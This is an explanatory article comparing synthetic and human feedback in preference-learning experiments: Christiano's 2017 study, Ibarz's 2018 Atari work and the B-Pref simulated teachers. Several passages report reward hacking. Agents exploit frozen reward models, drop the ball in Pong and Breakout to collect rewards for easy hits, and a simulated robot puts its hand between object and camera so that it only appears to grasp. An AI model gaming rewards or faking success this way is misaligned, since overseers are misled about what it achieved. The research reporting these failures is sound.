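# Synthetic and human feedback in alignment experiments: what simulated demonstrations and preferences gain in consistency and lose in realism

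## What synthetic feedback is and why experimenters use it

Many AI systems learn a task from people, who either demonstrate it or judge the system's attempts. With synthetic feedback, a formula, a trained agent or another AI model supplies the demonstrations or judgements instead, so researchers can test a learning method without recruiting anyone. Much of the evidence on how to train AI systems from human preferences comes from experiments with few or no human participants.

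The owner of a household robot can teach it to wipe the kitchen table by guiding its arm through the job while it records the movements. The recording is a demonstration, an example of the task from which a system learns by imitation. She can also watch two short videos of the robot's own attempts and say which is better, or that they are equal. Her answer is a preference label. A programmer can use many such labels to train a reward model, which predicts, as a number, how good she would find a new attempt. Her actual goal (crumbs gone, cups unbroken) exists only in her head. In an experiment, the researchers write the goal down as a scoring rule, say one point for each crumb removed and minus fifty for each broken cup. They treat this rule, called the true reward, as the real goal, hide it from the learner, and use it to grade the learner at the end.

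### Learning from preferences, step by step

For a real kitchen the rule is hard to write. It would have to work from the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a slightly wrong rule may satisfy the rule without satisfying the owner. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither program nor demonstrate, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training loop on that ability. Their learners were agents, programs that choose actions in a video game or move a simulated robot. The loop has four steps:

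1. The agent acts, and the computer stores what it did.
2. The computer picks two clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair drops out.
3. The computer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the labels collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that makes high-scoring actions more frequent, trains the agent on the reward model's scores. The agent's behaviour changes, which yields new clips to compare.

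Step 3 needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Add up the reward model's scores over clip A to get a total *a*, and over clip B to get a total *b*. The predicted probability that the rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

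With totals of 3 and 2, this comes to 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Totals of 5 and 2 give 0.95. Totals of 103 and 102 give 0.73 again, because only the difference enters the formula. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. To fit the model, the computer assigns each label a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training adjusts the scores to make the sum of these penalties small. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

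The same procedure works for text, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two answers to the same question replace the two clips, and the reward model is often a language model whose last layer outputs a single score instead of the next word.

### Where the labels come from when nobody gives them

A formula is the simplest substitute for the person in step 2. A scripted teacher is a program that gives preference labels by applying the true reward to each clip, with or without added errors. A scripted teacher that makes no errors, and so always picks the clip with the higher true reward, is an oracle. The synthetic labels of 2017 came from an oracle, although *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes them as wrong 10% of the time. The 10% was part of the reward model's assumption about raters. A formula can also simulate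 individual taste. The simulations in *From Weights to Words* (2026) used 50 synthetic participants, each with known preference weights and choices that followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

To produce synthetic demonstrations, researchers train an agent directly on the true reward until it does the task well, then record its behaviour. Metz and colleagues took their demonstrations from the best of several such agents. Agents can also supply the clips for comparison. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) created better and worse runs by replacing a set share of an expert's actions, from none to all, with random ones, then labelled every pair of runs by the true reward. Its largest set held 324 runs, or 52,326 pairs.

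No formula scores an essay or a chatbot's answer, so experimenters can simulate human judgment in two ways. They can use a single fixed reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the human rater throughout the experiment. It labels the data used to train a second reward model and also grades the result. Or they can prompt a language model, called a simulated annotator, to give the labels that a human rater would give. A language model can also simulate one particular person. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered a robot assistant's questions from a fixed written profile and was instructed not to invent preferences that weren't in it.

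### Why experimenters leave people out

Human feedback for a single training run can be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who averaged three to five seconds per comparison. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Cost becomes a problem when researchers want to compare methods.

Suppose a team wants to test ten methods on one Atari game and runs each method five times because training depends partly on luck. At 5,500 labels a run, the number of human labels in the 2017 Atari experiments, the fifty runs need 275,000 labels. If each label takes four seconds, one person working without pause would need about 306 hours, or more than seven forty-hour weeks. Seven games, as many as Christiano and colleagues used, would take over 2,100 hours. An oracle provides labels immediately.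 The effect is visible in the results of Christiano and colleagues, where the curves for synthetic labels average three or five runs and each curve for human labels shows one.

In this loop, the team cannot buy 5,500 labels once and reuse them for fifty runs, because each run produces its own clips. Two agents that start from different random settings soon behave differently, so labels on one agent's clips give little information about situations that only the other encounters. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they gathered all the labels at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Similarly, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference data for language models works best when the answers come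 from the model in training or a closely related one. But an experiment that fits its reward models once, on a fixed set of clips or answers, can reuse human labels freely, so the argument that every extra run needs new labels is much weaker there.

For text the price per label matters more, since reading two answers takes longer than watching two clips. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate about 1.30 dollars for a human-labelled pair and one to two cents for a synthetic one, a price that includes generating the answers. At those rates 275,000 pairs would cost roughly 357,000 dollars from people and 3,000 to 5,000 dollars from models. The human figure is a rough estimate based on the wage bill of an earlier dataset, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Lambert credits cheap synthetic data with opening this kind of research to many more groups.

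Synthetic feedback saves money and time, and it also lets experimenters measure exactly how well a learner has done. Nobody has access to a person's true reward, so nobody can measure how close a learner came to it. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no scoring rule, they had to present videos of the result. With a scripted teacher, the true reward generates every label, and experimenters can use the same reward to score the agent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for preference learning, gives this as a reason for simulating the teacher, along with the speed of the experiments. But the experimenters chose that reward themselves, so the score doesn't show whether the reward resembles anything a person wants.

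A program also lets experimenters change one kind of error at a time. They can't make a human rater judge exactly a tenth of the pairs wrongly and the rest correctly, or become short-sighted while staying careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues start from an oracle and alter one setting per experiment, so only that setting can explain a drop in performance. The simulated robot owner played by Claude had a second version that deliberately contradicted its own profile, which shows how a learning method handles a hostile or confused user. Real people make several kinds of error at once, and these experiments don't measure the combined effect.

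### Consistency and validity

Researchers often say they choose synthetic feedback for its reproducibility or consistency. They may mean that a labeller gives the same pair the same label every time, or that an experiment gives the same result when somebody runs it again. An oracle labels with perfect consistency, but training on its labels can go well on one run and badly on the next, so Lee and colleagues report results over ten runs. A scripted teacher that flips one label in ten at random will contradict itself, but anyone who reuses its random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices) gets the same flips.

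People label much less consistently than an oracle. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That is an extreme case, but in the same dataset, when one person rated two near-identical items differently, the ratings were 15 or more points apart about a fifth of the time.

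Language models fall somewhere in between. Banerjee and colleagues had a model vote 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness and 88% for summaries. A company may also update its model halfway through a study, which complicates rerunning the experiment. The team avoided this by using only models that anyone can download and keep.

Validity, unlike consistency, is about whether the result holds for people. A labeller that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but may be useless. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about humans. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give reliable ratings, but they will measure something other than what the researchers meant. One partial check on validity is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two labellers choose the same option. On helpfulness, the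 model that Banerjee and colleagues used for grading agreed with two human raters on 72% and 76% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 80%. The check covered only 50 comparisons, and the raters were two of the researchers. The grading model was also different from the one that voted 32 times, so the gap between these figures and the 92% is not meaningful.

Even a high agreement rate would not show that an experiment's conclusion is valid, because the conclusion is about methods, not single labels. A direct test is to run the experiment twice, once with simulated people and once with real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) and *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) both use this design. In the second study, the simulated users expressed their tastes in an exaggerated way that made them easy to infer, and the algorithms for inferring taste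 did not benefit the human participants.

When experimenters script a teacher that makes random errors, they assume that its feedback reflects a stable true reward plus noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some human ratings express no preference at all, and the errors they found were not symmetrical. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators scored content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Flipping labels at random would not reproduce this kind of bias.

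### Simulating people and replacing them

A program can also replace the human rater permanently. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless by having a language model choose between two answers at a time according to a short list of written principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that this general method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, performed comparably to human feedback on summaries and dialogue. The aim in such work is a good product, so the labels don't need to resemble human ones if the chatbot pleases its users, and an AI labeller that has fewer lapses than a person is an improvement.

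Simulation has another aim, which is to learn how a method would perform if people gave the feedback. The cases below are simulations, so the program has to copy human lapses too. The two aims can conflict. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose stated goal was to analyse methods rather than train a good model, made its simulated annotators more lifelike by adding variation and flipping a quarter of the labels. Human judges preferred the model trained on those labels to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the labels of a single, steadier annotator.

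## A game's own score as the judge: Atari and simulated robots, 2017 and 2018

Atari games suit preference experiments because their programmers have already written the scoring rule. A program, called an oracle, can label clips by their score, and researchers can then replace it with people and train on the same game again. Christiano and colleagues did both in 2017, on seven Atari games and eight simulated robots. In 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations to the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Human labels did clearly worse than the oracle's in three of their nine games, and much of the paper examines why.

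### The same tasks with two kinds of labels

The robots exist only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of the eight tasks, a body such as a one-legged hopper or the four-legged Ant has to travel to the right. In the other three, the robot has to balance a pole, balance two linked poles, or bring the tip of its arm to a red dot. The true reward for these tasks is a short formula built from positions, distances and speeds. In the games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders), it is the game's score with small changes.

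The team first removed everything else that could reveal the goal. It blacked out the score on the screen, since a reward model could have learned to read it. A simulated walk normally ends when the robot falls over, and a learner could infer from this alone that falling is bad, so the team let the simulation continue and added a penalty to the true reward instead. It also removed the usual penalty for straining the joints, because a person watching a video can't see how much force a motor uses. Removing this penalty made the comparison fairer to the human raters, but it also made the test easier than real life, where a goal can have parts that nobody sees in a two-second clip.

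In games where points are rare, both clips in a pair often contained none, so the oracle rated them equal. The human raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read a sentence or two about each task, and for Atari they also had to play the game for five minutes. One of the researchers labelled two robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

People gave 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per game. The oracle gave 350, 700 or 1,400 per robot task. The paper repeats these three numbers for the games, apparently by mistake, since the game results it describes come from runs with at least 3,300 synthetic labels.

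On the simulated robots, 700 labels were enough to come close to an agent trained directly on the true reward, and human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often achieved about as much as 3,300 synthetic ones. To explain the gap, Christiano and colleagues suggested that raters made mistakes, or that contractors who labeled the same run had different standards. They also pointed out that contractors worked at irregular times, which bunched the labels around whatever the agent was doing then. Synthetic labels given on the same irregular schedule would have had the same problem, but the experiment didn't test this, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from timing rather than from the human judgments themselves.

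With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward itself. This is odd, because the labels contain less information than the reward that produced them. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) called the result "highly unexpected" and wanted a more rigorous analysis. The team's explanation was reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal to guide a learner before it first reaches the goal. A reward model tends to assign some reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project and described a possible example from Pong in the notes published with his code, *learning from human preferences*. A reward model trained only on synthetic labels seemed to give a small reward whenever the paddle hit the ball. Some shaping therefore arises without human raters, who add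 more of their own.

### Where people did better, and where they failed

Among the simulated robot tasks, human feedback beat the oracle most clearly on Ant. The written instructions told contractors to put standing upright first, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The oracle used the true reward, which also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was cruder and helped less. The human raters were therefore applying a different rule, which the researchers had written for them, rather than judging the oracle's criterion more accurately. A scripted teacher with the same rule might have done just as well, but Christiano and colleagues did not try one.

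In the racing game Enduro, the driver has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random hardly ever passes one, so it can learn little from the score or from labels derived from the score. Human raters added information that the score lacked by rewarding any progress towards passing a car, and the agent improved to a level that *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) called superhuman.

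The benefit of human shaping depended on the learning algorithm, though. With the 2017 algorithm, agents trained on 5,500 synthetic labels scored 0 in Enduro. With a different algorithm, DQN, Ibarz and colleagues reached 1,600 points using 6,800 synthetic labels and 1,400 points using half as many, both without demonstrations. Human shaping had made up for poor exploration, so an agent that explored better could do without it.

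In Qbert, by contrast, human labels did worse than the oracle's. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour by landing on them. With the oracle's labels the agent eventually played nearly as well as one trained on the score, but with human labels it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of this game might be confusing and hard to judge. That is plausible, but the 2018 experiment used clips of about the same length and found no clear disadvantage to human labels in Qbert. The 2018 agents had first imitated an expert, which helps a great deal in this game, so poor labels may have mattered less. The 2017 failure may also have been bad luck.

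### One human run against several synthetic ones

Luck is a serious possibility because the human results come from single runs.

| Experiment | Tasks | Human labels per run | Human runs per task | Oracle runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | 8 | 700 | 1 | 5 |
| Atari, 2017 | 7 | 5,500 | 1 | 3 |
| Atari with demonstrations, 2018 | 9 | 6,800 | 1 | 3 |

In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz describes a very easy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, that had worked on an earlier run. He started three more runs with the same settings, and only one succeeded. If a method works a third of the time, a single run will make it look like a failure two times out of three, while five runs will include at least one success about 87% of the time. The win on Ant and the failure on Qbert are therefore both weak evidence. The 2017 finding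 that human feedback did as well as the oracle or somewhat worse on most of the fifteen tasks is firmer, since chance would have had to produce the same pattern many times.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more even comparison, with five runs for each kind of label on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Most of the difference came from one walking task, where the score was 108.1 with the scripted teacher and 90.8 with people. On several other tasks the two were almost level. Two of the scripted scores are identical to the last digit, possibly because of a copying error, so the averages may be slightly off. Because the behaviour is recorded, every run can reuse the same human labels, so averaging over runs evens out random variation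 in training but not the effect of who did the labelling.

Christiano and colleagues used only synthetic labels in the 2017 study's ablations, tests that remove one component of a method at a time to see what gets worse. They used 700 labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. On the robot tasks, the reward model learned much better from comparisons than from the exact total reward of each clip, apparently because the totals varied so widely in size. But the team had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Synthetic labels are equally consistent in either form, so the ablation could not test that reason.

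The same problem affects the choice of clips. The standard method trained several reward models and requested comparisons of the pairs on which their predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random, even when an oracle made the comparisons. Pairs on which the models differ may well be hard for people too, in which case human errors would be concentrated in the pairs the method selects. An oracle is as accurate on hard pairs as on easy ones, so the ablation may have overstated how well this method works with human feedback.

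Later researchers divided the work the same way. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences uses an oracle because of cost. In *CueLearner* (2025), a typical example, oracles gave the feedback for the repeated experiments and people gave it for a final navigation test on a real robot.

### Adding an expert's demonstrations

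Preference labels can only rank what an agent already does. If an agent never finds the first key in a maze, no clip will show it picking up the key. Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to address this problem. They kept all seven earlier games except Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores.

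An expert human game tester had recorded the demonstrations for an earlier project, playing between three and nine episodes of each game. The tester was very good at Montezuma's Revenge, averaging 33,220 points, but poor at Pong, averaging −8 and never finishing a game ahead.

The agent first learned to copy the tester, then played on its own while the computer drew pairs of 1.7-second clips at random. An oracle or a contractor labelled the first 500 pairs, and the reward model learned from those labels. From then on, training the agent alternated with collecting new labels. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. In some runs the computer also paired clips from the agent's early play with clips of the tester and automatically marked the tester's clip as better, which produced up to 1,000 more labels. These labels improved results in the three exploration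 games but worsened them in Breakout, where the tester played badly.

Most of the preferences were synthetic. Contractors replaced the oracle in only one version of the method, where they provided 6,800 or 3,400 labels. At the team's assumed rate of 750 labels an hour, one person would need about nine hours to provide 6,800.

Training on demonstrations and preferences together beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. Training on preferences alone achieved nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Human labels beat synthetic ones in Beamrider and did about as well in most games, but were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

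Timing may explain part of this. The oracle labelled new clips after each of the 500 rounds of training, whereas people labelled them about every six hours, or once in twelve rounds. An agent that learned a bad behaviour could therefore repeat it for much longer before a person could rate it poorly.

A NIPS 2018 reviewer was uneasy that so much depended on the oracle. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the contractors lacked experience or people are simply bad at giving preferences, and thought the oracle might just be helping the agent reconstruct the game's own reward. This last worry is partly right, because an oracle's labels do pass on the score indirectly, though in this experiment they covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

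### Four sources of failure

When an agent trained on human labels gets a low score, Ibarz and colleagues distinguish four possible causes:

- The reward model fits the data badly.
- The agent fails to find behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
- The raters mislabel clips.
- The raters want something other than a high score.

An oracle's labels contain no mistakes and reflect the same goal as the game's score. If an agent trained on them still does badly, the cause must be the reward model or the agent's own learning. To find out which, the team cut a trained agent's play into stretches of 25 or 1,000 steps and plotted the reward model's total for each stretch against the true total. With a perfect reward model, the points would lie on a straight line. If they lie on a line and the agent still plays badly, the cause is its learning.

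In most games, the rewards predicted by the model trained on synthetic labels were roughly linear in the true rewards, especially over longer stretches. The agents could still score far lower than agents trained on the true reward with the same demonstrations: 35,000 against 106,000 in Hero, and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air, because the penalty for ending the game was small and staying down gave it more time to shoot. The preference labels also failed to convey how many more points the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. Comparisons lose this information whether a person or a program makes them, since a clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100.

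The reward models could also be exploited, even after training on perfect labels for a few thousand clips. When the team froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it with no further labels, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found behaviour that the model scored highly and the game didn't.

Another NIPS reviewer asked whether the oracle was a reasonable stand-in for a person, and whether many pairs of clips differed by as little as 23 points against 24. In Enduro they did, because points build up continuously with the car's speed. Two nearly identical clips can differ by one point, and the oracle still prefers the higher-scoring one. The reward model never learned these distinctions, and its average penalty for wrong predictions was more than four times the theoretical minimum. But it learned to recognise crashes and other important events, and the agent played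 well.

In Qbert, the oracle's labels reflected whether the agent had covered one block or two in a clip, and human labels did not. Over 1,000 steps, though, the reward models trained on each followed the score closely, so the oracle's extra precision made little difference in these two games.

To test mislabelling, the team had the oracle give a fixed share of wrong labels and kept everything else the same. In the human experiments, between 5% and 10% of labels were wrong. Errors at that rate had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that few labels carry any information about them and a wrong one is harder to outweigh. The reward model was built to allow for one random human answer in ten. Because a random answer is right half the time, this amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs, which is close to the observed rate.

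Random errors therefore explain part of the result in Montezuma's Revenge and very little of the results in Pong and Breakout. But the test covers only errors that are equally likely on every pair. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs show a point scored in one clip and a long rally in the other. Random errors at a rate of 5% reverse two or three of those 50 labels, and the reward model still learns that scoring is better. If raters prefer the rally in all 50 pairs and agree with the score everywhere else, the error rate is still 5%, but the model learns that the rally is better. The B-Pref benchmark later introduced simulated teachers with several kinds of error.

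Ibarz and colleagues also don't say what they counted as a mistake. If they counted every disagreement with the score, their 5–10% figure includes labels from raters who saw clearly what happened but had a different idea of good play.

Some human errors also depend on what the camera shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the first study, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. An oracle that reads positions directly from the simulator can't make this mistake, and an oracle with random errors wouldn't make it more often as the agent got better at faking the grasp.

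### Deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, hits in Pong and Breakout

OpenAI's announcement described reward shaping by people as a strength, since a rater sometimes shapes the reward better than the programmer who wrote the reward function. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues reported a case in which it caused problems. Their annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, presumably to encourage that exploration. This created what they call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating a useless behavior because the reward model kept rewarding it.

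In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps. Dying does not change the score, but the human raters marked deaths down, and the agent became passive. To see how this can happen, suppose a risky jump earns 100 points one time in ten and kills the explorer the other nine. Jumping then adds 10 points to the score on average, and standing still adds none. But if the reward model has learned to subtract 20 points for a death, the jump's average reward is 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 points, so an agent that maximises this reward stands still.

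In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Rahtz's synthetic reward model also had a small bonus for hitting the ball. Good players do hit the ball, but rewarding hits causes problems when the reward for them outweighs the points. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents that could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because the game then restarted with an easy hit.

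The labels alone can't show whether the raters were wrong or had a different goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that there is more than one way to split behaviour into what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Someone who wants points but overrates survival can give exactly the same labels as someone who wants survival and judges it perfectly. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so an observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

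The 2017 guide for contractors lists hitting the ball with the paddle first for Breakout, ahead of breaking blocks, and a note for all the Atari games calls a clip that shows the agent dying "definitely bad". According to Ibarz and colleagues, their contractors, like those in 2017, were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip. If they also read the rest of the guide, they were following instructions when they marked down deaths and rewarded hits in Breakout. The Pong entry mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from going past one's own paddle, so the raters' emphasis on hits in that game seems to have been their own idea.

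The guide also told contractors that they would be "trying to teach an AI" to play, and people who think they are teaching may give different answers from people who are only judging. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using a bargaining game about splitting money, in which people changed their behaviour to instil habits they wanted an AI to have. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, participants training a virtual animal used rewards and punishments as comments on single actions, not as amounts for the learner to add up and maximise. A reward model does add them up, so if a rater approves of a hit in Pong as a comment on good technique, the agent can collect that approval repeatedly without winning a point.

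The numerical feedback people give also depends on how the agent is currently behaving, as MacGlashan and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Ibarz and colleagues cite this work to argue that people are bad at shaping rewards, but MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback makes useful teaching strategies possible, and they offer an algorithm designed to learn from it. On this view, the problem is with methods that treat changing feedback as one fixed reward.

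For Pong and Breakout this seems the best explanation, since it is hard to believe that any rater wanted an agent to lose the ball on purpose. The raters probably wanted good play, which the score also measures, but they gave credit for a means to it, and the agent then pursued that means for its own sake. Deaths are less clear, because a person might sincerely prefer an explorer who survives to one who scores, and would then be right to mark deaths down, whatever the effect on the score.

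The first study had already shown that labels can contradict the score without being wrong. Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, using about 1,300 labels that they gave themselves. The agent drives badly by the game's score, which an oracle would also use to label, but it did what they wanted for much of the time. For goals like this, they proposed having a person judge how well the trained agent meets the goal as stated in words. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues graded their agents by the score. A person's judgment could have shown whether their contractors were content with an explorer that stayed alive by doing very little.

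## Simulated teachers that make mistakes: the B-Pref benchmark

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues simulated only one kind of human error by flipping a share of an oracle's labels. Three years later, Lee and colleagues built a wider range of errors into B-Pref, a benchmark for comparing methods from different teams. They thought the oracles used in most earlier work were unrealistic because people err in many ways. But human raters were too slow for a shared benchmark and provided no true reward to grade methods against, so Lee and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable errors.

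### From two clips to one label

The program receives two clips, adds up the true reward in each, and works through five steps:

1. **Skip.** If both totals are below a threshold, the program discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything useful.
2. **Tie.** If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, it labels the clips equal.
3. **Short-sighted weighting.** Otherwise it computes a new total for each clip. The reward at the last step counts in full, the reward one step earlier is multiplied by γ (gamma), the one before that by γ², and so on. A γ below 1 imitates a rater who mostly remembers how the clip ended.
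4. **Noisy choice.** It picks one clip at random, with odds that depend on the weighted totals.
5. **Flip.** With probability ε (epsilon) it reverses its choice, like a rater who presses the wrong key.

If *a* and *b* are the weighted totals of clips A and B, the odds in step 4 come from

P(A over B) = exp(βa) / (exp(βa) + exp(βb)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(b − a)))

where, for a clip of H steps, *a* is the sum of γ^(H−t) × r(t) over all steps t, and r(t) is the true reward at step t. The constant β (beta) controls reliability. At β = 0 the teacher chooses blindly, and as β grows towards infinity it always picks the higher total. With β and γ both at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model itself assumes.

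The benchmark has an oracle teacher and five others that each change one of the oracle's settings. Suppose clip A earns 3, 1 and 0.5 points over three steps, a total of 4.5, and clip B earns 0, 1 and 3.3, a total of 4.3.

| Teacher | Setting | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | A |
| Noisy | β = 1 | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | B |
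| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | Tie, if the threshold exceeds 0.2 |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | No label, if the threshold exceeds 4.5 |

With a gap of 0.2 points, the noisy teacher prefers clip A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.55. The short-sighted teacher weights the three steps by 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so it scores clip A at 2.43 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.83 and clip B at 0 + 0.9 + 3.3 = 4.2.

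Reward scales differ between tasks, so Lee and colleagues set both thresholds at 10% of the current agent's average reward for a clip of the same length. The Equal teacher would therefore call this pair a tie once the agent averaged more than 2 points per clip, and the Skip teacher would discard it once the average exceeded 45.

B-Pref keeps β at 1 on every task, although β's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. A gap of one point gives the better clip a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of five points gives it a 99.3% chance. According to the reward formulas in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a clip can earn at most 50 points in B-Pref's walking tasks and 250 in its robot-arm tasks. The same β can therefore produce a teacher that often makes mistakes in one task and almost never does in another.

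### Wrong labels hurt, and ties can help

The benchmark has four simulated tasks. The two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. The agents receive joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and the true reward gives frequent feedback on progress.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE explores before it receives any labels, so that its first clips show varied behaviour, and it recalculates the rewards for all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE received up to 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and up to 20,000 on the arm tasks. The team measured success rate on the arm tasks and normalised return on the walking tasks, which is the true reward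 an agent earns divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the results so that one lucky run could not distort the comparison.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, but both often did poorly with the noisy and mistake teachers. Training the reward model as if every label were only 95% certain barely helped. Christiano and colleagues had made the same allowance for careless raters.

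How much a 10% error rate lowers performance depends on the learner and the training conditions. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), PEBBLE pressed the button 93% of the time when the teacher flipped 10% of labels. When the teacher flipped 30%, PEBBLE succeeded 22% of the time, even with twice as many labels. Cao and colleagues tested MRN, another preference-learning algorithm, on the same task and got 16% success with 10% of labels flipped and 2% with 15%.

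On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle did. One likely reason is that an oracle's labels train the reward model to separate clips that hardly differ, while a tie trains it to score them alike. Cheng and colleagues later reported a similar pattern for PEBBLE, which scored 620 on Quadruped with the oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. But the five oracle runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 194. MRN also did slightly worse with Equal and Skip than with the oracle, so the benefit may be specific to certain algorithms.

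### Random and systematic errors

Changing one setting at a time shows which errors harm learning, but Lee and colleagues did not fit β, γ or ε to observations of raters. They concede that the irrationalities "each individually may not exactly model real human behavior" and suggest combining several in one teacher. The 10% flip rate, however, is close to the 5–10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed.

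A more basic problem is that even combining these errors would not reproduce a person's misconceptions. The noisy and mistake teachers err independently on each label, so the majority is right given enough labels. A person with a misconception repeats the same error on every similar pair, so collecting more labels reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

Of the six teachers, only the short-sighted one consistently prefers a worse clip. It did little harm in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where PEBBLE's score fell from 877 to 763 on Walker and hardly changed on Quadruped or the button task. This teacher puts just over half its weight on the last seven steps of a 50-step clip, but that may matter little in these tasks because those steps look much like the rest if the robot walks steadily.

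All six teachers also compare clips using the true reward, even when they apply it badly. None simulates a rater who has a different goal, such as long rallies in Pong, or who judges clips by something other than the rewards inside them, as people often do.

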